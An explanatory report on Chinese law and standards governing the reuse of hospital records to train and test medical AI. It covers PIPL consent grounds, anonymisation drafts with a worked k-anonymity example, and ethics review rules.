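# How China governs the hospital records used to train and test medical AI

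## What is in a hospital record and why AI developers want it

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital keeps on a patient. Developers of medical AI use these records to train and test their models. Chinese hospitals and clinics handled 10.65 billion visits and 299 million admissions in 2025, according to *2025年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报新闻解读稿* (2026), the National Health Commission's summary of its yearly statistics. Most of the resulting records are non-public, meaning that outsiders cannot download or inspect them.

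The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general privacy law, has applied to hospital records since November 2021. It classes health information as sensitive personal information. Anyone who processes this information generally needs the patient's separate consent (consent to that one use, outside any bundle of terms) and must meet a stricter test of necessity, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Chinese firm Zhong Lun. Other rules on research ethics, data trading, medical software and exports add further conditions. Patients have good reason to keep a diagnosis private, but closed records make it hard to check how a model performed on real patients, which a doctor has good reason to ask before relying on it.

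### The contents of a record

Suppose a 68-year-old man goes to a city hospital with a fever and a cough, and doctors admit him with pneumonia for nine days, close to the average stay of 8.6 days that the National Health Commission reports for 2025. His file has coded fields for his name, identity number, date of birth, diagnosis (using the International Classification of Diseases), drugs and doses, and charges. It also has numerical laboratory results, temperature and pulse readings, a chest X-ray, perhaps a CT scan, and a radiologist's report on each image.

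The rest is free text that doctors and nurses type. An admission note sets out the complaint, past illnesses, family history and the first examination. Ward-round notes, written throughout the stay, record what the senior doctor thought that day and what the team changed. A discharge summary covers the nine days in about a page and gives the final diagnosis, the treatment and the instructions for home. If the man dies, a doctor completes a death certificate that lists the sequence of causes.

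Developers want a wider range of data than this. *卫生健康行业垂直大模型破茧之基石* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review of the data that medical models need, lists medical records as one of thirteen classes of material. It also covers pathology slides, recordings of heart and lung sounds, videos of operations, vaccination histories, gene sequences, insurance costs and published treatment guidelines.

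### Who holds the files

Public hospitals hold most hospital files. In 2024, fewer than a third of China's hospitals were public (11,754 of 38,710), but they handled 83.7% of hospital visits and 82.3% of hospital admissions, according to the National Health Commission's *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025). Serious illness is even more concentrated. The 4,111 tertiary hospitals, the top grade, took 63% of hospital admissions (161 million of 255 million). Developers who want long, detailed files on sick people therefore have fairly few hospitals to approach.

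However, one institution rarely holds a patient's whole history. Based on the commission's 2024 figures, residents average about seven visits a year, and more than half of all visits are to primary care, which includes village clinics and community health centres. The man with pneumonia might have years of blood-pressure readings at a community centre, an old scan at a county hospital and the record of his nine-day stay at the city hospital, in three different systems. In *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare*, Wang (2025) attributes this continued separation, despite national programmes for electronic records, to inconsistent data standards and differing hospital software.

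The state has been trying for some time to link patients' scattered records. Chambers describes a National Health Commission programme, the "Five Ones", that promotes a single health record, medical record, health card, health code and information platform across regions. By the end of 2024, 90.4% of public hospitals of the second grade and above took part in schemes for accepting one another's test results. These schemes spare patients repeat tests but do not merge their records. Image sharing is less advanced. The state medical insurer hopes to make CT and X-ray images shareable nationwide by the end of 2027, according to CCTV News' *农村困难群众住院报销超90% 医保兜底更坚实* (2026).

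Because files are scattered, a developer with data from the city hospital alone would see the man's pneumonia but not his medical history from the years before it, and probably not whether he was well a month later.

### How a language model uses records

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next, written $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. After "the X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower", a good model gives "lobe" a high probability. The model produces sentences by repeating this step, adding one token each time. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training.

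In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and, at each position, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the average of $-\log p$ over the whole text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Nobody has to label the text, so volume matters. Shen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. MMedC, a medical text collection in six languages from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has 25.5 billion, less than a five-hundredth as many. Developers can use hospital notes as raw text at this stage, usually to continue pre-training an existing general model.

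Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output the developer wants. For the nine-day stay, the input can be the ward-round notes and laboratory results, and the output can be the doctor's discharge summary. Hospital archives are unusually useful for fine-tuning because they already contain the desired outputs. Many developers add a round in which doctors compare two of the model's drafts and the developer trains the model towards the one the doctors prefer.

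Testing requires records that were not used in training. A model may score well on records it was trained on by recalling them, and the score would then be a poor guide to how well it will do with new patients. Developers therefore set aside test records before training.

A model can also use a record without being trained on it, in which case the record does not change the model's parameters. Doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital led the development of Med-Go, a language model that retrieves a patient's history and offers suggestions during the consultation, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026).

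### What real notes contain that textbooks lack

AI developers are no longer short of textbook knowledge. Zhao (2026) notes in *White Paper on AI Healthcare Governance*, a study from the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 already reached or passed the human pass mark in medical examinations, and much stronger models have followed.

Ward notes are harder to interpret than exam questions, which are written to include the relevant facts, leave out most others and have one right answer. The notes contain abbreviations, typing errors and symptoms that turn out to be irrelevant. "Suspected tuberculosis" may stay in the file after a test has ruled it out, and the first day's diagnosis may be replaced on the fourth. The relevant facts are spread across dozens of entries, and their order matters. The file also records what the doctors did next and how the patient fared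 up to discharge.

Shen and colleagues list the defects that make such data hard to prepare: recording errors, missing values, formats and time stamps that differ between departments, and written notes that contradict the diagnosis from the scan. A heart trace with many readings a second is hard to line up with nursing entries made by the minute. Cleaning can remove some of these defects, but a developer who removes them all ends up with something close to the exam question again, while the finished model will have to work on untidy records.

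The number of files matters as well. Shen and colleagues describe "dataset blind spots", which are combinations of patient variables that have no examples in a dataset. The more variables a dataset records for each patient, the fewer patients share any particular combination. Thirty yes-or-no attributes allow about 1.07 billion combinations, more than three times the number of admissions in China in a year. No single hospital can cover many of these combinations, and the gaps are worst for rare diseases, so developers want records from many hospitals.

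Open datasets are a limited substitute for Chinese hospital records. Researchers have long relied on American collections such as MIMIC-III, which covers some 40,000 patients, and eICU, which covers 200,000 admissions, but these are in English and come from intensive-care wards. Shen and colleagues list twelve shared datasets, of which only MMedC is Chinese, and it consists of general medical text. They also mention a corpus of about three terabytes, from a project led by Shanghai's health commission, that is mainly for epidemic warning and managing chronic disease.

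In Shen and colleagues' review, the evidence that specialist data improve a model is weaker than advocates suggest. The review cites scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, of 67.2% for Med-PaLM, a Google model adapted to medicine, and 60.2% for general GPT models. Both scores come from an early generation of models. They also measure exam performance, so they support medical training in general more than the use of hospital records.

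### How widely Chinese hospitals use AI

Chinese hospitals have become AI developers themselves. China Daily reported that by October 2026 Med-Go was running in 46 community health centres in Shanghai's Pudong district and in more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere. West China Hospital in Chengdu says that its documentation agent, which drafts notes for doctors, generated over 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved more than 300,000 hours of paperwork, or about 16 minutes a record. A developer who later trains on the hospital's records will be training partly on text generated by another model.

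AI has also spread quickly in primary care. By August 2026, AI decision support for general practitioners had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, according to a health commission official cited in Yicai's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026). That is roughly a third of all county-level areas. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China Focus* (2026) that the health app of Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, had served more than five million residents by mid-August. It also reports that doctors used to open a separate program for AI support, whereas newer systems connect to the hospital's own software and show prompts on the screen doctors already use.

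People's Daily's *哪些“AI医生”已上岗？* (2026) reports that some of these tools come from leading tertiary hospitals and now serve patients in community centres and county hospitals. Those patients tend to be less ill, and their files are shorter, so a tool that works well at the hospital that built it may not work well there.

Most of these figures show reach, and daily use is harder to measure. Xinhua's *La inteligencia artificial médica profundiza sus raíces en hospitales de China* (2026) reports that some doctors at East Hospital were reluctant to use Med-Go at first because it could take 20 to 40 seconds to answer, and that uptake depended partly on whether each department's head favoured it. The best evidence on individual clinicians comes from a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries and regions, including 435 Chinese clinicians. Worldwide, 49% used AI in their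 work and only 37% thought current tools trustworthy. According to Caixin's *报告：中国临床医护应用AI比例高于全球水平* (2026), Chinese clinicians used AI at a higher rate than the global one.

China's national guidelines from November 2025 call for widespread use of AI in primary care, specialist decisions and patient services by 2027, and for near-universal AI assistance in primary care by 2030. The research firm IDC, quoted by Xinhua, estimates the Chinese market for healthcare AI applications at 3.54 billion yuan (528 million dollars) in 2025 and expects it to reach 14 billion yuan by 2030.

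### From the ward to the model

There are six stages between the pneumonia patient's hospital stay and a commercial model. The hospital creates the record. Its staff or a contractor remove names and other identifiers. How thoroughly they do this determines whether the law still treats the result as personal information. An ethics committee approves the reuse. The hospital, or a body acting for it, licenses the data to a developer, sometimes through a data exchange. The developer trains a model, and someone tests it on records set aside for that purpose. The order varies, and a hospital that builds its own model can skip the licence.

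Patients want good treatment and may well welcome better tools, but they do not want an employer or a neighbour to learn of a psychiatric admission. Shen and colleagues also list identity theft and health fraud as risks, because medical datasets often contain names, identity numbers and contact details.

The hospital is usually the handler, the PIPL's term for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal information. It can use its archive to publish research, build its own model and perhaps earn income. But Zhang Qi, an associate dean at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told China Daily that worries about privacy and data security can make hospitals reluctant to share, according to Xinhua. Zhao also points to liability, because once AI is used in clinical decisions, responsibility for harm can extend beyond the doctor to the developer and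 the supplier of the data.

An ethics committee reviews research that involves people and judges whether a project justifies the risk to patients, who may never hear of a study that uses their old records. AI developers want large numbers of files from many hospitals, in a common format and with reliable labels. Zhang counts the lack of shared standards and the cost of labelling and storage among the main constraints on medical AI. A data exchange is a licensed marketplace where sellers register and list datasets. To attract trade, it needs hospital data in a form that sellers can lawfully offer.

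Several regulators with different aims share responsibility for hospital records. According to Chambers, the National Health Commission oversees clinical services and health information, the Cyberspace Administration of China covers data and AI, and the National Medical Products Administration registers diagnostic software as a medical device. The National Data Administration, established in October 2023, is responsible for data resources and for bringing them into wider use. An official there could worry that a hospital archive is going unused, while an official at the Cyberspace Administration could worry that the same archive might leak.

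Doctors who use the finished tool have no formal role in this chain, although they bear much of its risk. When a doctor at East Hospital disagrees with Med-Go's conclusion, the doctor decides. To decide well, the doctor needs some idea of which patients' records the model was trained on and how well it performed on others, but in most cases only the hospital and the developer can see those records.

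## When a record stops being personal information under Chinese law

A hospital that wants to give the pneumonia patient's file to a developer will usually delete his name and identity number first. The PIPL may still protect the file, because his age, district and dates of stay could be enough for someone to recognise him. If so, the hospital and the developer keep all their duties under the law. If nobody could recognise him, the PIPL no longer applies and doesn't prevent the developer from copying, combining or reselling the file without asking him.

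### The definitions in Articles 4 and 73

Article 4 of the PIPL defines personal information as all information, in electronic or other form, that relates to an identified or identifiable natural person, except anonymised information. Article 73 defines de-identification as processing data so that nobody can identify a specific person from it without additional information, and anonymisation as processing data so that nobody can identify a specific person from it or restore the original.

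In a hospital, the additional information needed to re-identify a patient nearly always exists. Staff replace the man's name with a research number and keep a list matching numbers to names so that they can correct errors or add later visits. Anyone with the list can identify him, so the file is only de-identified and remains sensitive personal information. The hospital still needs his separate consent or another legal ground to share it, and he can still ask for a copy. Article 51 lists de-identification alongside encryption as a security measure that handlers should take, so de-identifying a file does not exempt it from the law.

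Handlers rarely invoke the exemption for anonymised data. Xu (2024), a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, calls it a "zombie" clause in *复活僵尸法条* and attributes its disuse to the common assumption that anonymisation must leave zero risk of re-identification. Article 73 sets no acceptable probability of re-identification, method or time limit, and it does not specify who would be trying to identify the patient. A hospital lawyer who certifies a dataset as anonymous would have little in the law to support that decision if someone later recognised a patient in it.

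### Standards that try to make the line testable

Several standards address this gap, though none is binding law. The oldest is the 2020 guide to health data security, GB/T 39725 (the "T" marks a recommended standard). It sorts health data into five levels according to how widely a hospital may share them, from public data up to details such as HIV records, which only the treating staff should see. It also allows research without the patient's authorisation on a "limited data set", meaning partly de-identified records that could still identify someone. The PIPL came later, ranks higher and has no such category, so a hospital that relied on this part of the guide today would take a risk. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *如何挖好医疗数据这座金矿* (2026), a commentary by a Party School academic, still lists the guide among China's rules for medical data.

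The National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee (TC260) proposed a national standard on anonymisation in August 2025. According to Mok, in *Guidelines and Evaluation Methods for Anonymization of Personal Information*, the draft treats anonymisation as a special case of de-identification that achieves irreversibility and an extremely low, though not zero, risk of re-identification.

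On 24 November 2025, TC260 released three draft practice guides on identifying, de-identifying and anonymising personal information, according to JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025). Under the identification guide, a person is identifiable if someone could distinguish them from everyone else in a group, so a record can be personal information even without a name in it. Under the anonymisation guide, data must pass all three of its tests, which require that nobody can single a person out, link records or infer facts about a person, according to Bird & Bird's *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*.

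In the usual sense of these terms, singling out means isolating the one row that belongs to the man with pneumonia. Linking means discovering that a hospital row and a community centre row concern the same man, even without learning who he is. Inference means working out something new about him, such as his diagnosis. The linking test is awkward for medical AI because developers want his blood-pressure readings, old scan and hospital stay in one history, and a research number that joins the three would seem to fail the test.

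These TC260 texts appear to have still been drafts in early December 2026. Consultation on the national standard closed on 26 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025), a policy tracker's timeline, lists no later step. TC260 has also reopened the Personal Information Security Specification, an older standard that supplied many of the current definitions, for consultation from 17 June to 16 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).

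Beijing has moved faster than the national committee. The city issued technical rules on anonymisation in late 2025, according to the People's Daily Overseas Edition commentary. *Technical Requirements for Data Anonymization Processing* (2025), the May 2025 draft, describes the approach in detail, although the city may have changed it before issuing the rules. The Beijing International Big Data Exchange wrote the draft, having already produced trial rules with a state research institute, *数据清洗、去标识化、匿名化业务规程（试行）* (2023), partly to help intermediaries vet datasets before a sale. The exchange runs a data marketplace, so it gains when more data pass the city's test.

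Under the Beijing draft, an evaluator asks two questions about a dataset. The first is whether the user could identify anyone "without additional information", which is also the PIPL's test for mere de-identification. Anonymised data therefore differs from de-identified data on the second question, whether the user could restore the original. To answer it, the evaluator considers existing, public and foreseeable methods and how much money and time they would take. A hospital can release a dataset that passes, or it can keep riskier data in a controlled environment, an isolated system where approved users compute on the data and take out only checked results. If a dataset still fails after repeated rounds of processing, its users must go on protecting it as personal information. Passing helps researchers because, as the drafters note, studies using anonymised data can skip ethics review.

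The draft does not apply to unstructured data, which includes ward notes. A hospital could first convert its notes into coded fields, but the text would be lost.

One industry text, the Internet Society of China's *Application Guidelines of Anonymization Technology in Internet* (2025), took effect on 18 August 2025. Companies including Tencent and Kuaishou drafted it, and it is voluntary.

### k-anonymity on six patients

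For tables, the Beijing draft and the Internet Society's guidelines both recommend k-anonymity. It depends on indirect identifiers, which are facts such as age or district that, unlike a name or identity number, identify a person only in combination. A table is k-anonymous if at least k people share each combination of indirect identifiers that occurs in it. An intruder who knows that a patient is in the table, and knows the patient's indirect identifiers, will then find at least k matching rows and pick the right one with probability at most $1/k$.

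Here are six invented patients at a Shanghai hospital, after staff have deleted the names:

| Row | Sex | Age | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | 68 | Xuhui | Pneumonia |
| 2 | Male | 66 | Pudong | Lung cancer |
| 3 | Male | 69 | Minhang | Pneumonia |
| 4 | Female | 43 | Pudong | Gallstones |
| 5 | Female | 41 | Xuhui | Depression |
| 6 | Female | 44 | Minhang | Gallstones |

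Each combination of sex, age and district occurs once, so $k = 1$. A neighbour who knows that a 68-year-old man from Xuhui was in this hospital goes straight to row 1. The hospital can blur the columns by replacing ages with five-year bands and districts with the city:

| Row | Sex | Age | City | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | 65–69 | Shanghai | Pneumonia |
| 2 | Male | 65–69 | Shanghai | Lung cancer |
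| 3 | Male | 65–69 | Shanghai | Pneumonia |
| 4 | Female | 40–44 | Shanghai | Gallstones |
| 5 | Female | 40–44 | Shanghai | Depression |
| 6 | Female | 40–44 | Shanghai | Gallstones |

Now three rows match the neighbour's description, so $k = 3$ and the chance of picking the right one is 1/3. The diagnosis is easier to guess, because two of the three men had pneumonia. The neighbour can guess pneumonia and be right with probability 2/3 without knowing which row is which. If all three had it, the neighbour would be certain of the diagnosis. Two further measures address this problem: l-diversity requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive field (here both groups have two), and t-closeness requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table.

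How large k should be depends on where the data are going. The Beijing draft and the Internet Society use the same formula:

$$A = K \times S \times E$$

$K$ is the size of the smallest group. $S$ is a scenario coefficient, which the Internet Society sets at 1/3 for use inside an organisation, 1/5 for sharing outside it and 1/20 for publication. $E$ measures how well the environment protects the data, with 1 as the middle value. The data qualify if $A$ is at least 1. The six-patient table scores $3 \times 1/3 \times 1 = 1$ and passes for use inside the hospital, but it scores 0.6 and fails for sharing with an outside developer. If the hospital deleted the sex column and widened the age band to 40–69, all six patients would form one group and the table would pass with a score of 1.2, but the developer could not learn from it how illness varies with age or sex.

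The environment coefficient is the weak part of the formula because evaluators set it by judgment and neither text gives an upper limit. With $E = 5$, a table in which some patient is unique would score $1 \times 1/5 \times 5 = 1$ and could go to an outside developer. The Internet Society separately recommends minimum values of 3, 5 and 20 for $K$ in its three settings, which would prevent this, but the Beijing draft has no general minimum.

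The draft includes a worked example of a hospital database with more than 15,000 cases of surgery on the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. The hospital deletes names, replaces record numbers with research numbers, puts ages into five-year bands and keeps only the city of each address. It shifts laboratory results randomly by up to 5% and suppresses features that occur in fewer than one patient in a thousand. The targets are at least five records ($K \geq 5$) and at least three different sensitive values in each group, and the smallest group has seven records.

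The drafters put an intruder's success rate in the example below 0.01%, even if the intruder knows the patient's sex, age band and region. But if the intruder also knows that the patient is in the data, the chance in a group of seven is 1/7, or about 14%. A chance of 0.01% would require a group of 10,000. The sample record also gives the admission date as the baseline plus 73 days. The original date, 15 March 2023, is 73 days after 1 January, so anyone who guesses that the hospital counted from New Year's Day can recover the exact date.

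### What one line of free text does

Suppose the hospital adds each patient's discharge summary to the blurred table, and the summary in row 1 says the patient's fever began two days after his granddaughter's wedding in Suzhou. The neighbour remembers the wedding, and neither of the other two men's summaries mentions one, so k falls from 3 back to 1. The neighbour can now read the rest of the man's summary, perhaps including treatment for depression ten years earlier that he never talked about.

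Software that finds identifiers in notes looks mainly for names, numbers, dates and addresses, so it is unlikely to flag a wedding. Staff can decide which columns of a table count as indirect identifiers, but in a note, any fact that an acquaintance might know can serve as one. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, so adding a column for weddings would not solve the problem. If the hospital counted the whole text as an identifier, k would be 1 for practically every patient, since two full-length ward notes are almost never identical.

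The Internet Society runs into the same difficulty in an example of training text for language models. The text advertises a photography club, and the drafters replace the organisers' names, telephone numbers, email address and street address with invented ones. They leave in the club's name and its account name on Weibo, a social network, so a reader could probably look up the real contact details in a minute or two. The drafters concede that no technique can guarantee finding all the personal information in such text.

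### Can a clinical note ever be anonymous?

The argument that a hospital record cannot be anonymized is that the hospital keeps the original. Chinese rules require hospitals to keep inpatient records for at least 30 years. As long as the original note exists, hospital staff can search the archive for a sentence from the supposedly anonymous copy and find the patient. On this argument, the copy fails Article 73 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires that nobody can restore the data.

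Taken strictly, this argument applies to far more than notes. A row with twenty exact laboratory values is usually unique, and the hospital could match it to the archive as easily as it could match a note. Almost nothing derived from patients except totals and averages could then be anonymous. The exclusion in Article 4 would have hardly any use in medicine, making it what Xu calls a zombie clause, and legislators seem unlikely to have intended this.

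The usual reply is that identifiability depends on who holds the data. The Internet Society adopts this view in its guidelines, under which data do not count as restorable if the recipient has no access to the additional information, has no lawful means of re-identifying people, or would need unreasonable time, effort or resources. The bus driver's summary is personal information for the neighbour, but arguably anonymous for an engineer in another city who reads it in a controlled environment with no internet connection, no copy of the archive and a log of every query.

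European regulators are moving the same way. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that, under draft guidelines the European Data Protection Board published on 7 July 2026, one dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) explains that, for data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of re-identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, and that a contractual ban on re-identification carries less weight than a legal one.

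The wording of the PIPL is the main obstacle in China to the relative view, under which anonymity depends partly on what information the holder lacks. Article 73 mentions additional information when it defines de-identification but not when it defines anonymisation. On the relative view, the two definitions would be nearly the same, and a hospital could take a file outside the law by keeping the list of names in another building. A supporter of that view can answer that a controlled environment involves much more than a missing list. But only the courts, the legislature or the regulators, not an industry association, can settle what Article 73 means.

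Anonymisation can also fail in practice if notes leak, because a summary that was anonymous to the engineer becomes personal again once a patient's neighbour can read it. Doctors whom a developer hires to label notes may come from the same city as the patients and recognise them. A model may also reproduce parts of its training text, which raises the separate question of whether the model itself contains personal information. APPA, a forum of Asia-Pacific privacy regulators, warns in its *Guide to Getting Started with Anonymisation* (2025) that re-identification methods keep improving. The Beijing draft therefore requires regular reassessment, but a hospital that finds a new risk in the third year may no longer be able to recall every copy.

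Under the Internet Society's guidelines, the department that wants to share the data assesses its own result, and the same organisation's legal or compliance department typically supervises. Patients bear the harm of any mistake, but they have no part in the assessment and would probably never learn of it.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed two reforms to the anonymisation exemption. Qi (2021), then a researcher at Jilin University, argues in *我国个人信息匿名化规则的检视与替代选择* that identifiability is a matter of degree, and that an all-or-nothing rule ignores the risk that remains after processing. Qi would keep anonymised information subject to the law, as a low-identifiability class with lighter duties. Xu would keep the exemption and make it usable by presuming that information is anonymous when a handler has designed the processing properly, and by giving regulators and users further grounds to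 accept the result.

Xu's approach looks workable for tables, since a hospital can measure the size of each group and show its calculation. Qi's fits clinical notes better, because a note in a well-run closed environment carries a small risk, and somebody should remain responsible for it. But Qi's approach would require amending the PIPL, while Xu's needs only a new reading of it.

Officials still treat anonymisation as experimental. In October 2026 Shanghai's cyberspace and data offices said they would explore anonymisation pilots in health care, finance and commerce, according to National Business Daily's *上海* (2026). Until there is a binding rule, a cautious hospital will treat its free-text notes as de-identified personal information wherever they are sent, so it needs the patient's consent or another legal ground before a developer can use them.

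## Consent and ethics review for reusing records

Before anyone trains a model on a pneumonia patient's notes, the hospital needs a legal ground under the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). If the training counts as research, an ethics committee normally has to approve it too. A hospital that meets one requirement may still fail the other.

### The grounds in Article 13

Article 13 lists seven grounds for processing personal information. Consent comes first, and a handler that can rely on one of the other six does not need it. Here is how each ground would apply to training a model on the man's file:

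| Ground | Could it cover model training? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, if he agrees to this use specifically |
| A contract with the person, or staff management | Hardly, since the hospital can treat him without training a model |
| Duties set by law | Only if a law requires the processing |
| Public health emergencies, or urgent protection of life, health or property | Perhaps in an epidemic, but not routinely |
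| News reporting and media scrutiny in the public interest | No |
| Information that is already lawfully public | No, because the file is closed |
| Other circumstances set by laws or administrative regulations | Only if such a rule exists |

Chinese law does not include scientific research among the grounds for using personal information without consent. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) contrasts this with European and American law. The EU's data protection regulation generally prohibits the processing of health data, with an exception for scientific research. Under the American health privacy rule, a review board can waive the need for the patient's authorisation if the risk to privacy is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and the researchers need the information. The researchers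 must also protect the identifiers and plan to destroy them.

A public hospital could argue that research is one of its legal functions and therefore falls under "duties set by law". Tian and Ning accept that this ground may cover some uses of health information, but they think legislation should clarify its scope. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Healthcare AI 2025*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners. They concede that asking patients for consent again may not be feasible, but they find no exemption for reusing health data for a new purpose and no rule that treats such reuse as compatible with the original use. The 2020 guide to health data security lets outsiders request data from hospitals, but according to Zhang and colleagues this route covers only non-identifiable data and non-profit purposes.

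### Why consent to treatment does not cover training

Articles 28 and 29 set the stricter rules for health information. Besides the necessity test, Article 28 requires a specific purpose and strict protective measures. Article 29 requires handlers that rely on consent to obtain separate consent. Under Article 14, consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit, and the handler must ask again if the purpose, the method or the type of information changes.

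When the man was admitted, he agreed to tests and drugs. The hospital could probably process his data for his care under the contract ground, so it may have no consent to data processing that it could now extend. If he did sign a data form, its purpose was his care. Training a model that will serve other patients, perhaps for a company's profit, is a different purpose with different recipients, and Article 6 requires processing to relate directly to its stated purpose.

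A hospital might argue that reusing a patient's records to build a better model improves care, and that the patient may benefit from it on a later visit. This argument is most plausible when the hospital builds and uses the tool itself. It is much weaker when a developer takes the data away, because under Article 23 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a handler must name the recipient and obtain separate consent before giving personal information to another handler.

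Tian and Ning cite a similar mistake by a British hospital trust, the Royal Free London, which gave Google DeepMind about 1.6 million patient records to develop an application for detecting acute kidney injury. Britain's privacy regulator found that the trust had not adequately told patients how it would use their information, and the medical purpose did not make up for this.

Hospitals could add a line about AI research to the admission form, but a sick patient who needs a bed is in no position to negotiate. Tian and Ning describe agreement in such conditions as closer to passive acceptance, and they note that bundled privacy policies often do not distinguish one use from another. A line in a bundled form would also fail to meet the requirement for separate consent. Zhang and colleagues advise hospitals to explain the AI's function and risks and obtain consent before treatment, but that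 consent covers the patient's care and does not settle whether his records may be used to train the next version.

Even with valid signed consent, a developer must meet the necessity test in Article 28. A developer training a model to summarise pneumonia admissions would struggle to show that it needs a patient's psychiatric history from ten years earlier.

### Documenting the ground in advance

The June 2026 draft revision of GB/T 35273, the Personal Information Security Specification, would make it harder for hospitals to find a legal justification after they have started using records. According to an article on the legal site Conventus Law, a new chapter would require organisations to identify and document their legal ground before processing starts. They could not change it arbitrarily, and their privacy notices, processing records, impact assessments and audits would all have to agree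 with it.

The draft also narrows the individual grounds for processing data. An organisation could rely on a legal duty only where a specific law or administrative regulation imposes a concrete obligation to process the data, and it could not use the information for other commercial purposes. That would weaken the case for reusing records on the basis that research is one of a hospital's general functions. Consent given by default or under pressure would be invalid, and the organisation would have to keep evidence of what the person agreed to, when and how, and of any withdrawal.

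Suppose the hospital lists "contract" as its legal ground for using the patient's data during the nine-day stay. If a developer asks for the file two years later, the hospital cannot relabel that ground as consent and has to ask the patient for it.

The draft amendments to China's national standard on personal information protection follow the PIPL's existing legal grounds, so they do not add one for research. Li and Zhou (2026), in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, note that the standard is not binding, although companies and regulators use it as a benchmark. Li and Zhou also report that a new appendix gives examples of which ground fits which situation. Hospitals would have good reason to read it closely.

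### Who reviews the research

Since February 2023, ethics review has followed measures issued by the National Health Commission and three other government bodies. The 2016 measures applied to medical institutions. According to the official Chinese text, the 2023 measures also apply to universities and research institutes. They cover research on health records as well as experiments on people. Anyone who provides health records for research counts as a "research participant", so a patient can be one without ever meeting a researcher.

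A hospital committee normally does the review. Researchers who want to use existing data must show where the data came from (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024). The committee considers the study's scientific value, its balance of risk and benefit, its privacy protections and the quality of its consent process. Approval requires votes from more than half of all members, and members with a conflict of interest must step aside. After approval, the committee checks on the study at least once every 12 months.

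Ethics committees can use a shorter procedure for studies of minimal risk, which usually means risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination. The chair appoints at least two members to review the study and report to the full committee. If they disagree, the study goes to a meeting. Researchers often try to use this procedure for old records because nobody receives a drug or an operation, but whether the risk is minimal depends on how well the hospital has protected the records.

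Research at several hospitals needs ethics review at each one. A developer who wants records from 30 hospitals therefore needs decisions from 30 committees, although 29 of them can use the shorter procedure to confirm the lead hospital's opinion. This partly explains why a developer might prefer one very large hospital to many small ones, even though the model would be trained on a narrower range of patients.

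When a hospital supplies data to a company for research, Article 28 of the ethics measures makes the hospital responsible for understanding the whole project. They must agree in writing how the company may use and handle the data, and the hospital must supervise the proper disposal of the data when the research ends. The article covers samples and data but not trained models, so a company could delete the data and still keep a model trained on it.

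Committees may also lack the expertise for this work. Chen and colleagues recommend adding members who know information security, and *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析*, a Chinese article on reviewing medical AI research, recommends inviting software engineers and computer scientists. A physician can judge the risk of an extra blood test from experience, but needs technical knowledge to judge whether a language model might reproduce a discharge summary from its training data.

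### Exemptions and old records

Article 32 of the measures lets a study skip ethics review if it causes no physical harm, involves neither sensitive personal information nor commercial interests, and falls into one of four classes: research on lawfully obtained public data or on observations that do not interfere with public behaviour, research on anonymised data, certain research on existing biological samples, and certain research on cell lines from biobanks.

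Hospital records can qualify for exemption from ethics review as anonymised data. Records that are only de-identified do not qualify, and they also fail the condition on sensitive information. Properly anonymised records meet both requirements, but a company using them to train a product for sale would still have a commercial interest, so its study would need review.

The measures do not define "commercial interests". A university team with public funding probably has none when it starts, but it may later license its model to a company. A cautious team would apply for ethics review before starting, because a finished study can no longer get prior review.

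Article 33 requires researchers to obtain a signed consent form before they begin, and the 2023 consent chapter has no general waiver for archived records. The chapter's only clause allowing consent after the study covers psychological research, where knowing the purpose could distort people's answers.

The 2016 measures allowed a committee to waive the signed consent form for research on identifiable data if the researchers could no longer find the person and the project involved neither personal privacy nor commercial interests. Chen and colleagues, writing after the 2023 measures took effect, still describe these conditions as a route to a waiver. The closing articles of the 2023 measures do not repeal the earlier text, so a committee has some basis for using it. But the conditions are narrow. A hospital that has a patient's telephone number could hardly say that it cannot find the patient,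 and a commercial model would fail the condition on commercial interests in any case.

An ethics committee's waiver of consent does not exempt researchers from the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). The last legal ground in Article 13 of the PIPL requires a law or an administrative regulation, and the ministry measures that allow these waivers are neither. If the records still identify patients, researchers with a valid waiver may therefore have no legal ground for processing them.

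### The 2026 guidelines on medical imaging

In August 2026 the medical ethics subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), guidelines for AI research on medical images. Under the guidelines, researchers should obtain written consent using a form and process approved by an ethics committee, use dynamic consent (which patients can update over time) where necessary, and let participants revoke their consent. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that participants may revoke it at any time.

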